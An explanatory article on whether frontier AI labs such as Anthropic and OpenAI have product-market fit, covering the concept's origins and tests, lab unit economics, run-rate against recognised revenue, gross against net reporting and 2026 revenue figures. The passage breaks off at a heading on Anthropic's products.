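# Product-Market Fit and Commercial Trajectories of Frontier AI Labs

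## What product-market fit means for a company that sells AI models

Product-market fit is an investors' term for a match between what a company sells and what a large group of customers wants. It comes from writing about young technology companies, and analysts now apply it to frontier labs, which develop AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Sales have grown very fast at two of these labs, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was fourteen times that of a year earlier, and the programmer Simon Willison has argued that both labs have found product-market fit. But the term is older than either company and carries assumptions that suit ordinary software better than AI models.

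### Origins of the idea

According to *12 Things About Product-Market Fit* (Griffin, 2017), the investor Andy Rachleff, formerly of Benchmark Capital, developed and named the concept of product-market fit. Rachleff drew on the practice of Don Valentine, the founder of Sequoia Capital, who looked for a giant market first and the right founders second, because an investor can replace the people in a company but cannot change its market.

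Later writers quote the definition of product-market fit that the software entrepreneur Marc Andreessen gave in *Product/Market Fit* (2007): "being in a good market with a product that can satisfy that market". He credited Rachleff with the formulation. Andreessen thought the market mattered more to a startup than its team or product, because a product that basically works will sell if many people want it, while even an excellent one will fail if few do. He gave videoconferencing as an example of a terrible market, though it no longer is one.

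Andreessen thought founders could always feel whether they had fit. Without it, customers get little value from the product, word of mouth does not spread, sales take too long and many deals never close. With it, customers buy as fast as the company can make the product, or usage grows as fast as the company can add servers. Cash accumulates, the company hires sales and support staff as quickly as it can, and reporters and investment bankers call. He assumed, in a parenthesis, that the company could make money at scale, meaning that it spends less to win a customer than the customer brings in. That was a mild assumption for most software companies in 2007, but much of the disagreement about frontier labs is over whether they can make money at scale.

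### Threshold or matter of degree

Andreessen treated fit as a threshold. He divided a startup's life into before and after fit, and told founders they could ignore almost everything else until they reached it. SKMurphy's 2010 essay *Product-Market Fit is a Fraction Not a Bit* instead proposed a number between zero and one for how well a product solves a problem for a particular set of customers at a particular time. That number can fall, because early markets change quickly, rivals bring out better products and new technology can make a whole category obsolete.

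Andreessen's business partner had reached a similar view a few months earlier. In *The Revenge of the Fat Guy*, Horowitz (2010) described Loudcloud, a cloud-computing company the two had built. Four months after its founding, Loudcloud had booked $12 million in contracts, a rate of $36 million a year. Then Exodus, another company in the business, went bankrupt in September 2001, and demand for cloud services from financially shaky companies fell to nothing. Loudcloud had to rebuild itself as a software company, Opsware, which found product-market fit in one small market after another. Customers had apparently stopped trusting such sellers to survive, though nothing in his account suggests that the original product had got worse. Any company that lives on investors' money faces the same risk.

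Rachleff thought fit was more durable than that. In remarks Griffin collected, he said a company with fit is extremely hard to dislodge, even for a rival with a better or cheaper product.

Writers on AI mostly side with Horowitz. Tunguz, an investor, argues that models now change so quickly that companies must constantly re-establish their fit. Verna's *The Product-Market Fit Treadmill* compares fit to a subscription that a company has to keep renewing, and Balfour's *The Four Fits* describes how the fit of Chegg, a homework-help company, collapsed in a few months. These arguments mainly concern companies that build on the labs' models or compete with them, but labs can hurt each other in the same way. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 partly to a period when its models compared less well with its rivals'.

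Slower growth is still much less severe than what happened to Loudcloud. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) offers a likely reason. A lead on benchmarks, the standard tests of model ability, has a half-life of six to twelve months, but the difficulty of switching does not fade in the same way. Customers have integrated Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, deeply into their software pipelines and compliance procedures, and replacing one model with another does not undo that work. Companies can therefore lose product-market fit, some faster than others, so a claim that a lab has it needs to specify a date and a group of customers.

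### The usual tests

The best-known survey comes from Sean Ellis, a marketer whose clients included Dropbox and Eventbrite. Ellis asks existing users how they would feel if they could no longer use the product, and says that a company has fit if at least 40% answer "very disappointed". In an interview with the blog Venture Hacks, he described a company that scored 15% to 20%, put off its growth targets, reworked the product around the users who loved it and later passed 50%. Ellis chose the 40% line after comparing nearly 50 startups, and has admitted, in a passage that Venture Hacks reprinted, that it is a bit arbitrary. According to Kromatic's *Product Market Fit Survey*, a score under 40% probably means that a company lacks fit, but a higher score doesn't guarantee that it has it. People also say they want things they would never buy, so Balfour, in *What Product Market Fit Indicators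 Don't Capture*, prefers to find ways of making them pay.

To measure retention, an analyst takes a cohort of customers who started in the same period and plots the share who remain active over time. In an example from Lenny's Newsletter, 100 people join in January and 25 are still active in July, so six-month retention is 25%. According to Sequoia Capital's *What Is Retention?*, a curve that keeps falling towards zero is a sign that the product lacks fit, and one that flattens means that some group of users has found lasting value in it. Occasionally the curve turns upwards as lapsed users come back, which Sequoia calls a smile. Subscription businesses often plot dollars instead of customers.

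AI products attract many customers who pay for a month or two out of curiosity and then leave. Rodriguez and Immerman (2025), in *Retention Is All You Need*, call them "AI tourists" and suggest measuring retention from month three, once most of them have gone. Suppose a cohort pays $100 in its first month, $60 in month three and $66 in month twelve. Its revenue in month twelve is 66% of what it was in the first month, but 110% of what it was in month three. The second figure may well predict the remaining customers' behaviour better, but it leaves out the $40 drop in monthly revenue before month three. Rodriguez and Immerman also work for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture firm with an interest in making AI companies look durable.

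A third test is whether demand exceeds supply. For sales to businesses, Lauten and Ulevitch's *Product-User Fit Comes Before Product-Market Fit* (2019) looks for early customers who are ready to pay more and new customers who ask for access faster than the company can serve them. It also warns against reading too much into a small group of enthusiasts. If two hundred people love a product, it suits those users, but their enthusiasm doesn't show how many more people like them exist.

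### How a lab earns and spends money

A model is a very large set of numbers that a computer uses to turn a request into a reply. Training sets those numbers by running the model over enormous quantities of data, and a lab pays for it before it has anything to sell. Inference is running the trained model to answer a request, and the lab pays for it every time. Both use compute, the chips and data-centre capacity that Anthropic gets largely from cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving its customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for researching and developing future models. These figures come from the registration document it filed with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public, as reported in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn,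 2026).

Labs measure use in tokens, pieces of text that are often a word or part of one. Many customers connect their software to a model through an API (application programming interface) and pay for each token they send and receive. This is called consumption revenue because it rises and falls with use. Kahn reports that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the half came from enterprise customers who pay this way. Some larger customers get a lower price per token by committing to a minimum spend over several years.

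Agents have increased token consumption. An agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps with little supervision, and each step uses tokens. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* connects Anthropic's growth to customers who deploy more agents on longer tasks. The bills can be much higher than customers expect, and Forrester's *Anthropic's Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* reports that some organisations have already pulled back because of the cost.

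Individuals can pay a flat monthly subscription. Employers may buy seats, at a fixed fee for each employee with access, and pay for usage on top. Revenue from seats depends on headcount, which AI may reduce. Balfour points to sellers of customer-support software, whose clients now employ fewer support staff. A lab can also offer its product for free and sell advertising alongside the answers, though Rijo found no sign in the S-1 that Anthropic intends to.

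The remaining route is resale. According to Sacra, developers can get Claude directly from Anthropic or through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry. A cloud company that resells a model typically keeps part of the price. Amazon and Google are Anthropic's resellers, and also its shareholders and its two largest suppliers of compute.

### Why the tests strain

Ordinary software is expensive to write, but serving one more user costs almost nothing. That is why Chen could write in 2011, in *When has a consumer startup hit product/market fit?*, that making money was pretty straightforward and the real risk was failing to attract millions of users. An AI lab's costs, however, rise with every reply. Under a flat subscription, the heaviest users cost the most to serve, so the lab may lose money on the same users who would say in Ellis's survey that they would be very disappointed to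 lose the product.

Subsidised prices also make product-market fit harder to judge. A lab with enough investor money can sell below cost, and strong demand or retention at that price is weak evidence of how many customers would pay the full cost. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was several times what it spent on serving customers, which suggests that its average sale more than covers the cost of inference, though particular plans may still lose money. Shortages are ambiguous too, since a lab that has ordered too little compute will turn customers away even if demand is modest.

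AI models are also replaced quickly. In *The Cinderella “Glass Slipper” Effect*, Aubakirova (2025) tracked developers on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to hundreds of models. Almost 35% of those who first used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025 were still using it five months later, and Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet kept roughly 40% of its May cohort to the fourth month. Developers who adopted either model in the autumn left much faster. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick, which had no clear technical lead at launch, never gained a loyal cohort. Aubakirova concludes that a model has only a short time at the frontier to win lasting users. However, a lab's income depends on keeping customers, even if they change models. A developer who moves from Claude 4 Sonnet to its successor is counted as leaving the older model but keeps paying Anthropic.

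Growth on this scale also needs outside capital. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* puts OpenAI's 2025 revenue at $13.07 billion and its costs at $34 billion. Those figures come from the journalist Ed Zitron's reporting, which the Financial Times verified, not from a public filing. Rijo reports that Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026 and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. Anthropic will therefore need most of its capital later, to pay for the compute it has agreed to buy. Money raised from investors doesn't meet Andreessen's description of product-market fit, which refers to money from customers.

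### Three separate questions

Asking whether a lab has product-market fit can mean asking any of three things: whether customers want the product, whether they will keep paying for it, and whether their payments cover the costs. Surveys and waiting lists provide evidence about demand. Cohort data and contracts provide evidence about continued payment, although many of Anthropic's contracts let customers reduce their use or leave with little or no notice, according to Kahn. An analyst needs the accounts to assess costs, and the answer can depend on whether those costs include training or only inference. The venture firm First Round includes repeatable unit economics (the gain or loss on each sale) in its higher levels of fit. Andreessen's definition leaves out profit, and this narrower meaning is more useful here because it allows for a product that customers love but that loses money.

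An invented company, Tern, trains a model to draft contracts and sells it to small law firms for $100 a month. A thousand firms sign up in January, others are waiting, and 60% of users say they would be very disappointed to lose it. Customers plainly want the product. By April 640 firms still pay, and the same 640 pay in December, so retention has leveled off. Each firm's use costs Tern $70 a month in inference, leaving $30. But Tern has to train a new model every year to keep up with its rivals, at a cost of $100,000 a month, so it loses $80,800 a month overall. It would break even at 3,334 firms, and an investor might reasonably fund its growth to that point.

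Now Tern adds an agent that reads whole case files, which doubles the inference cost for each firm to $140 a month. At the flat fee, Tern loses $40 a month on every firm. It switches to charging by use, which raises the typical bill to $200, and half the firms leave.

| Monthly figures | Paying firms | Revenue | Inference | Left before training | Left after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fee, before the agent | 640 | $64,000 | $44,800 | $19,200 | −$80,800 |
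| Flat fee, with the agent | 640 | $64,000 | $89,600 | −$25,600 | −$125,600 |
| Charge by use, with the agent | 320 | $64,000 | $44,800 | $19,200 | −$80,800 |

Tern's revenue is $64,000 a month throughout, so revenue alone would not show that the company had begun to lose money on every customer, or that it had then lost half of them. Annual contracts would make revenue even less informative, because firms that had stopped using the product would keep paying until their renewal dates. Rodriguez and Immerman therefore advise companies with such contracts to watch usage.

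## Establishing how much revenue a lab has

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026). OpenAI's was $10 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Anthropic published its figure on 2 November in an amendment to its S-1, its filing with the US securities regulator. OpenAI gave its figure to investors on a call, and an unnamed person passed it on to reporters. The two companies also count sales made through cloud partners differently. For most of the year, outsiders had few quarterly figures and relied on run rates, which measure the current pace of sales rather than the total sold over a period.

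### Run-rate and recognised revenue

Recognised revenue is the revenue a company counts under accounting rules for a completed period. A lab recognises revenue as it provides the service, so a customer who pays $120 in advance for a year adds $10 a month. Run-rate revenue is sales from a recent short period scaled up to a year, as though "that pace held steady for twelve months", as The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue run rate tops $65bn, a source says* puts it. A lab that sold $1 billion last month has a run rate of $12 billion, even if it sold nothing the month before.

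Anthropic's run-rate formula treats its two main kinds of customer separately. It multiplies the last 28 days of consumption revenue by 13 and a month of subscription revenue by 12, then adds the results. For example, $300 million of consumption revenue in 28 days and $50 million of subscription revenue in a month would give a run rate of $3.9 billion plus $0.6 billion, or $4.5 billion. Karen Kwok, a columnist at Reuters Breakingviews, reported the formula in May 2026 and attributed it to "a person familiar with the matter", so it is not an official definition. Willison (2026) reproduced the passage. Anthropic may use 28 days for customers whose spending follows the working week because every 28-day period has exactly four weekends, while the number in a calendar month varies.

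For a company growing this fast, an estimate of annual revenue depends heavily on the length of the period it is based on. In late May Anthropic announced that its run rate had passed $47 billion. That same week, Kwok, in *Anthropic’s turbo-growth is only half the AI story*, got about $31 billion by doubling the sum of reported first-quarter revenue ($4.8 billion) and forecast second-quarter revenue ($10.9 billion). She wanted a conservative figure to compare with a proposed valuation of $900 billion. It was much too low as a guide to the year, because Anthropic's revenue had reached $33.24 billion by the end of September, according to a CNBC report quoted in *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026).

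A run rate can also magnify a single unusual sale. Willison (2026) repeated an anonymous consultant's story, first published by Axios, about a client that spent half a billion dollars in one month because it had set no limits on its employees' use of Claude. Multiplied by 12, that spending would add $6 billion to Anthropic's run rate, but it would add only half a billion to recognised revenue, since the client would presumably not repeat the mistake.

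### Did Anthropic invent its run rates?

Anthropic started 2025 with a run rate of about $1 billion and ended it with about $9 billion. If it had grown at a constant percentage rate, its run rate after a fraction *t* of the year would have been 9^*t* billion dollars. Revenue for the year is the area under that curve:

(9 − 1) / ln 9 ≈ 3.64

Steady exponential growth therefore implies revenue of about $3.6 billion. The S-1 has $4.585 billion, about a quarter more.

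Most of the gap is because Anthropic grew faster early in the year. flyingpenguin's *Where's Ed* (2026), a blog post, lists the run rates that Ed Zitron collected from press coverage and the company's announcements. Under steady growth, the run rate would have been $3 billion at mid-year and $3.6 billion at the end of July, but the listed figures are $4 billion and $5 billion. Reaching a given run rate sooner brings in more revenue over the year, even if the year-end run rate is the same. Joining the listed figures with straight lines, with the October figure placed mid-month, gives about $4.4 billion in revenue for the year.

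That leaves a difference of about $0.2 billion. A figure based on the last 28 days reflects sales from about two weeks earlier, on average, and at Anthropic's average growth rate in 2025, two weeks added nearly 9% to sales. If the company already used its 28-day formula then, this delay would more than explain the difference.

The same list of run rates had earlier been used as evidence against Anthropic. On 9 March 2026 its chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, said in an affidavit for the company's lawsuit against the Department of Defense that Anthropic's revenue to date was "exceeding $5 billion". Zitron had added up the revenue implied by the run rates and got roughly $6.66 billion. flyingpenguin reasoned that an executive trying to impress a court would have given the largest figure he could, so the total must be much closer to $5 billion than to $6 billion. It concluded that the run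 rates were 25% to 35% too high, and suggested that Anthropic might be annualising its best week or even its best day. It also considered whether the run rates included signed contracts for services not yet delivered.

Willison thought Anthropic was unlikely to have invented the figures, because it had included them in its fundraising announcements. Lying to people who had just invested $65 billion would be securities fraud, and the S-1 would soon expose it. The technology analyst Benedict Evans (2026) made the same point in his newsletter, writing that a few people were still trying to persuade themselves that the revenue was made up.

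The filed accounts rule out flyingpenguin's reading of the affidavit. Anthropic recognised $4.585 billion in 2025 and $4.731 billion in the first quarter of 2026. If its lifetime total had been only about $5 billion on 9 March, it would have earned at most $0.4 billion in the first 68 days of the year and then $4.3 billion in the last 22 days of March. That is an annual rate of more than $70 billion, when the company was claiming $30 billion. Rao's statement was true, but the minimum it gave was well below the actual total. Zitron's $6.66 billion was much closer, though probably still too low.

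Sacra gives the quarterly figures from the filing. The table lists them next to the run rates that Anthropic or the press announced at the time.

| Quarter of 2026 | Recognised revenue | Multiplied by four | Run rates announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.731 billion | $18.9 billion | $14 billion (12 February), $19 billion (3 March) |
| Second | $11.555 billion | $46.2 billion | $30 billion (6 April), $47 billion (May) |
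| Third | $16.956 billion | $67.8 billion | over $65 billion (end of July) |

The second quarter offers the clearest comparison. Its revenue multiplied by four is $46.2 billion, and the run rate passed $47 billion in May, the middle month of the quarter. Third-quarter revenue is also consistent with the run rate of over $65 billion that Anthropic gave investors for the end of July, if sales grew only slowly in August and September.

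The first-quarter run rates were, if anything, too low. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Nears $20 Billion Revenue Run Rate Amid Pentagon Feud* (2026) reported the $19 billion figure from unnamed people, and the others came from Anthropic. Drawing straight lines between them gives an estimate of about $4.0 billion in revenue for the quarter, $0.7 billion less than the accounts show. Inflated run rates would have made the estimate too high. The two-week delay is again the likely cause, and it matters more when sales triple in about three months.

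The run rates Anthropic announced reflected real sales of about the right size, and nothing now supports the suspicion that it invented them. However, quarterly accounts can't confirm any single 28-day figure, and Anthropic could have picked flattering moments for its announcements.

### Gross and net reporting

Under gross reporting, a lab counts the full price of a sale made through a cloud company as revenue and the cloud company's share as an expense. Under net reporting, it counts only the part it keeps as revenue.

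Under US accounting rules, how much of a sale through a cloud company a lab reports as revenue depends on who controls the service before the customer gets it. If the lab does, it is the principal, the cloud company is its agent, or middleman, and the lab reports the full price. If the cloud company takes control of the service and resells it, the cloud company is the lab's customer, and the lab reports what the cloud company pays it. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor quoted in Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026), says the decision depends on who controls the client relationship and who is ultimately responsible for delivering the product.

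These questions have no obvious answers for an AI model. The lab trains the model and decides when to replace it, but the cloud company may hold the customer's contract, send the bill and run the model in its own data centres.

Suppose a customer pays $100, the cloud company keeps $20, and the lab spends $40 on inference. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explains that Anthropic lists its partners' share under sales and marketing, so the gross column lists the $20 there too.

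| A $100 sale through a cloud company | Gross | Net |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 | $80 |
| Inference | $40 | $40 |
| Gross margin | 60% | 50% |
| Cloud company's share, as an expense | $20 | none |
| Left for the lab | $40 | $40 |
| Left for the lab, as a share of revenue | 40% | 50% |

The lab ends up with $40 either way, but gross reporting makes its revenue 25% larger. It also raises the gross margin, because the cloud company's share is recorded under marketing, which isn't deducted in calculating gross margin. The final margin falls because the same $40 is a smaller part of a larger total. An analyst who corrects only the revenue before comparing two labs will still get their margins wrong.

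Anthropic reports gross revenue, while OpenAI records only its share of certain sales through partners such as Microsoft and regards net revenue as the more accurate measure. The objection to Anthropic's method is that it counts money that goes to the cloud companies. Anthropic answers that it is the principal in each transaction and the cloud companies are distribution channels, so their share is a selling expense, much like a commission. McKenna thinks neither lab is necessarily wrong. She told Axios that two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions, depending on their contracts and the arguments they made to the regulator.

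OpenAI's objection is a good reason not to compare the two headline figures directly. It is not evidence that Anthropic has overstated its revenue, since the accounting rules allow both methods and Anthropic deducts its partners' share before calculating its profit or loss. The regulator normally publishes its correspondence with a company after reviewing an S-1, and Anthropic's letters should contain its full argument for calling itself the principal.

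### OpenAI's revenue

OpenAI has not filed accounts with the regulator, and it has put off any public listing until 2027. Its best-documented figures come from the audited accounts for 2025 that Zitron obtained (Tolomia, 2026, *OpenAI's leaked financials reveal soaring losses as it prepares to go public*). Those accounts show revenue of $13.07 billion, up from $3.7 billion in 2024 (Garfinkle, 2026, *OpenAI’s balance sheet remains the most mysterious—and consequential—in business*). About 9% of the 2025 revenue came from two of OpenAI's investors. Cape Fear Advisors lists $867 million from SoftBank and $303 million from Microsoft. Summaries of the accounts agree on revenue but not on the loss for the year, which Tolomia gives as $38.5 billion and Cape Fear Advisors as $60.4 billion.

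The 2026 figures come from OpenAI's statements and from investor disclosures reported by the press. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put first-quarter revenue at $5.7 billion, according to Kwok. The $10 billion for the third quarter was nearly 50% more than in the second, so second-quarter revenue must have been about $6.7 billion, less than 20% more than in the first. Wheatley (2026) wrote *OpenAI falls further behind Anthropic, with disappointing revenue growth and mounting losses* in August, soon after that slow quarter. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* first reported the third-quarter figure and attributed the rebound to demand for OpenAI's newer models and business products.

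OpenAI's run rates are harder to establish. Evans wrote around the end of May that the company had "apparently" passed $30 billion. That looks early, because its second-quarter revenue multiplied by four is about $27 billion. In early September, Axios reported that OpenAI was on track to exceed $40 billion.

On 29 September, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, cited unnamed sources who said that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion and that its sales to businesses had more than doubled since July. Nine days later, KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*, a Reuters story, reported that OpenAI had told investors its annualised revenue for September was almost $50 billion, and described this as a drop from what OpenAI had signalled earlier. The Irish Times' *OpenAI tells investors revenue run rate is $20bn below earlier indication*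 (2026) also treated the $70 billion as OpenAI's own earlier figure for September.

Other reporters gave a different explanation. According to *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026), the higher number was an attempt to "gross up" OpenAI's revenue because investors wanted a figure calculated by Anthropic's method. *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’* (Dina, 2026) also traces the difference to the investors. It cites a Bloomberg report that OpenAI expects to reach a run rate of $70 billion by the end of the year, which is another possible source of confusion.

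According to Mills, both numbers cover the same month of sales, one counted gross and the other net. Some readers took the change for a restatement, but a restatement is a company's correction of accounts it has already issued, and OpenAI had issued none for September.

Third-quarter revenue, which became public a month later, supports this. A run rate of $70 billion is about $5.8 billion a month. If OpenAI had earned that much in September on a net basis, its usual method, only $4.2 billion of the quarter's $10 billion would remain for July and August, or $2.1 billion each. Those months would have been slightly worse than an average month in the spring, and sales would then have almost tripled in September. A run rate of $50 billion needs only $4.2 billion in September and leaves $2.9 billion for each of the other two months. That is still a steep rise, but believable for a company with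 popular new models. So $70 billion can't have been OpenAI's September run rate on a net basis.

### Comparing the two labs

Anthropic appears to have overtaken OpenAI in revenue in the second quarter of 2026. OpenAI's revenue rose from $5.7 billion in the first quarter to about $6.7 billion in the second, while Anthropic's rose from $4.7 billion to $11.6 billion. By the third quarter, Anthropic's reported lead was $7 billion.

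Converting either Anthropic's revenue to net or OpenAI's to gross would put that last comparison on the same basis. A source familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios that net reporting would reduce its revenue by about 6% to 10%, which would bring its third quarter down to between $15.3 billion and $15.9 billion. If the $70 billion and $50 billion run rates are the same sales counted both ways, gross reporting makes OpenAI's revenue 40% larger, and its third quarter would be about $14 billion.

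| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Anthropic's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| As each lab reports it | $17.0 billion | $10 billion | $7.0 billion |
| Both net | $15.3–15.9 billion | $10 billion | $5.3–5.9 billion |
| Both gross | $17.0 billion | about $14 billion | about $3 billion |

Changing the reporting method could add 40% to OpenAI's revenue but take no more than 10% from the other lab's, possibly because OpenAI keeps a much smaller part of each partner sale. A lab that keeps $20 of a $100 sale would report $80 more by switching to gross reporting, while a lab that keeps $80 would report only $20 less by switching to net. The labs may also sell different proportions of their output through partners. Mills doesn't break down the extra $20 billion, and a ratio taken from September may not apply to July and August, so the $14 billion is the least certain number in the table.

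Anthropic is ahead in every row. The accounting method could explain as little as $1 billion of its reported lead or as much as $4 billion, depending on the measure used. Gross revenue is a better guide to demand because it more closely reflects how much customers spend on each lab's models, and the labs are closer together on this measure. Net revenue is more useful for judging whether a lab can pay its bills, since it better reflects how much money reaches the lab.

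Growth rates depend less on how revenue is counted, as long as the share of sales made through partners stays about the same. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter, down from about 144% in the second, and OpenAI's grew by nearly 50%.

### Which figures to trust

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is the most reliable source for either company, because it contains audited annual accounts and the company faces legal liability if it misleads investors. However, according to its cover, the information is incomplete and may change, and the regulator has not ruled on its accuracy. US rules require an audit of completed years but allow unaudited accounts for part of a year, so the $4.585 billion for 2025 has been checked more strictly than any quarterly figure for 2026. Cape Fear Advisors adds that auditors do not have to name the matters they found hardest to test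 until a company's first annual report after listing, and expects revenue recognition to be among the hardest judgements for a frontier lab.

Six days before Anthropic filed, Scherer argued in *Block the IPO* (2026) that there was strong reason to distrust the company's public statements about its finances, and that the regulator should stop the share sale. Scherer is a fellow at the Open Markets Institute who works on policy responses to the bursting of an AI bubble. His distrust had some basis when the public had little more than run rates to go on, but it is harder to justify now that the run rates agree with the accounts.

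Other critics accused Anthropic of hiding its third-quarter results, because the original S-1 had full accounts only up to June. Mowshowitz replied that 26 days was too short to prepare statements to the standard of an S-1. He expected them in the next amendment, and they arrived a week later. Before then, Cape Fear Advisors had used the original filing to estimate third-quarter revenue at about $16.9 billion, which was almost exactly right.

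Figures that a company gives its investors come next. The law against securities fraud applies to them too, and Anthropic's can now be compared with its accounts. Kwok gave revenue of $4.8 billion for the first quarter and a forecast of at least $10.9 billion for the second. The filed figures were $4.731 billion and $11.555 billion. For the third quarter, Mowshowitz quoted a Bloomberg figure of $16.8 billion, and the filed figure was $16.956 billion. The reports of completed quarters were within 2% of the filed amounts, and the forecast was about 6% too low. OpenAI's $10 billion comes from the same kind of source and is probably about as accurate, though nobody outside the company can yet check it against a filing. However, these figures usually reach the public through one anonymous person, who may not say how the company calculated them.

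Leaks are generally less reliable, but they also vary more in quality than any other kind of source. OpenAI's 2025 accounts were leaked, but an auditor had examined them and the Financial Times verified them, so they deserve more trust than a number from an investor call. The $70 billion run rate was also leaked, but it was a single number from unnamed people, without the definition needed to interpret it, and it misled readers for nine days.

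Outside estimates are the weakest evidence, although they are often the most recent. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's run rate had reached $80 billion by the end of October. That is 18% above annualised third-quarter revenue, which is plausible for a company still growing quickly, but the fourth-quarter accounts will be the first real check.

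## Finding out which products earn the money

OpenAI's revenue grew by nearly 50% in the third quarter of 2026, mostly from business customers. Its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said that business sales had doubled since the second quarter, consumer sales had risen by 20%, and each now made up half of revenue, according to *OpenAI第三季度营收预计增长50%，达到100亿美元* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal report. Rough figures for both quarters can be calculated from the third-quarter total of $10 billion.

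| OpenAI revenue, 2026 | Second quarter | Third quarter | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses | $2.5 billion | $5 billion | 100% |
| Consumers | $4.2 billion | $5 billion | 20% |
| Total | $6.7 billion | $10 billion | nearly 50% |

The second-quarter total matches the Bloomberg figure cited in 凤凰网's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026), so Friar's percentages are at least consistent with what investors heard. Businesses supplied about three-quarters of the growth. If consumer sales had instead fallen by 20%, the total would still have risen by 25%, and an outsider who saw only the total would not have known about the decline at ChatGPT.

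### Ways of dividing revenue

An analyst can divide a lab's revenue by product, type of buyer or way of charging, and the resulting categories often don't match. Anthropic's Enterprise plan, for example, starts at $20 a month per seat, with usage charged on top at API rates, according to Sacra. An employee who uses $480 of tokens in a month would presumably add $20 to subscription revenue and $480 to consumption revenue, although the employer is buying a single product. A programmer with a personal plan may use the same product and add only to subscription revenue.

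Friar divided OpenAI's revenue by type of buyer, while Anthropic's filing divides its revenue by pricing method. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) lists four sources of income: consumer subscriptions, enterprise offerings, usage-based APIs and advertising. A large company's API spending could count as either enterprise or API revenue. Neither lab's published totals show how much customers spend on coding, the number that most arguments about product-market fit depend on.

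### OpenAI: from subscriptions to business sales

ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in 2022, attracted users long before it earned much. Willison (2026) writes in *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit* that by February 2023 it was the fastest-growing consumer app in history but "certainly wasn't making any actual money". In February 2026 OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users, of whom 50 million, or 5.6%, were paying consumer subscribers. By the autumn it had about 1.2 billion weekly users and about 100 million subscribers, a little over 8%.

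OpenAI gained about 22 million paying users and 200 million free users in the third quarter, according to 孙 (2026), in *曝OpenAI三季度收入突破670亿*, which summarises reporting by The Information. That implies it had roughly 78 million subscribers among 980 million weekly users at the end of June, or about 8%. The paying share therefore rose mostly between February and June and has barely changed since.

Subscribers increased about 28% in the third quarter, but consumer revenue increased only 20%. New subscribers may be choosing cheaper plans. Timing probably explains part of the gap too, since someone who subscribes in September adds at most one month's payment to the quarter. On these figures, the average subscriber pays between $16 and $18 a month.

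OpenAI is trying to earn money from everyone else through advertising. It began testing advertisements in 2026, in the free version of ChatGPT and in a paid plan called Go. On 31 August, OpenAI announced that the advertisements had reached a run rate of $1 billion in less than 200 days and that tens of thousands of advertisers were using them. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) noted that advertising agencies had complained on LinkedIn only days earlier that the advertisements were not performing. Some early advertisers may just be trying out a new medium, so their first purchases are weak evidence of whether they will come back.

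Friar said in early December that the advertising run rate had been $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday (30 November). EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) notes that retailers advertise unusually heavily around that date, so the pace may not last. Even at $3 billion, advertising would be about 6% of OpenAI's revenue and bring in less than $3 a year per free user, compared with roughly $200 per subscriber.

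Business customers have changed OpenAI's revenue mix much more. The company released Codex, its coding agent, as a command-line tool in April 2025 and as a cloud service in May, a few months after Anthropic launched Claude Code. In 2026 it put more resources into Codex and dropped some other projects, including a video app. Friar attributed the growth in business sales to coding and cybersecurity products and to Dots, a platform for running AI agents inside companies. She also said sales to small and medium-sized businesses grew more in the third quarter than in the previous six quarters combined.

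Other sources give different explanations from hers. 孙 credits API sales of OpenAI's newer language and image models, and The Straits Times also cites aggressive price cuts. OpenAI has not disclosed how much each product contributed, so outsiders can't tell whether Codex has found a lasting market or whether developers bought more tokens because prices had fallen.

OpenAI may also have sold less to businesses than it could have. Many large companies prefer to buy software through the cloud provider they already use, and Friar said that OpenAI's contract with Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, had restricted its sales through other providers. She credited Anthropic with showing her how well selling through cloud providers works, and expects it to help OpenAI considerably in 2027.

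The growth then stopped, at least for a while. OpenAI's run rate at the end of November was roughly $50 billion, the same as two months earlier and about 20% below the company's internal expectations, according to *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). The figures come from anonymous sources who spoke to the Wall Street Journal and partly blamed the poor reception of GPT-6.2. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that insiders also said customers had not increased their spending. Advertising grew by $1 billion or more over roughly the same period, so the rest of OpenAI's business must have stayed flat or shrunk slightly. Nobody has reported whether the weakness was among consumers or businesses.

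### Anthropic: from the API to agents

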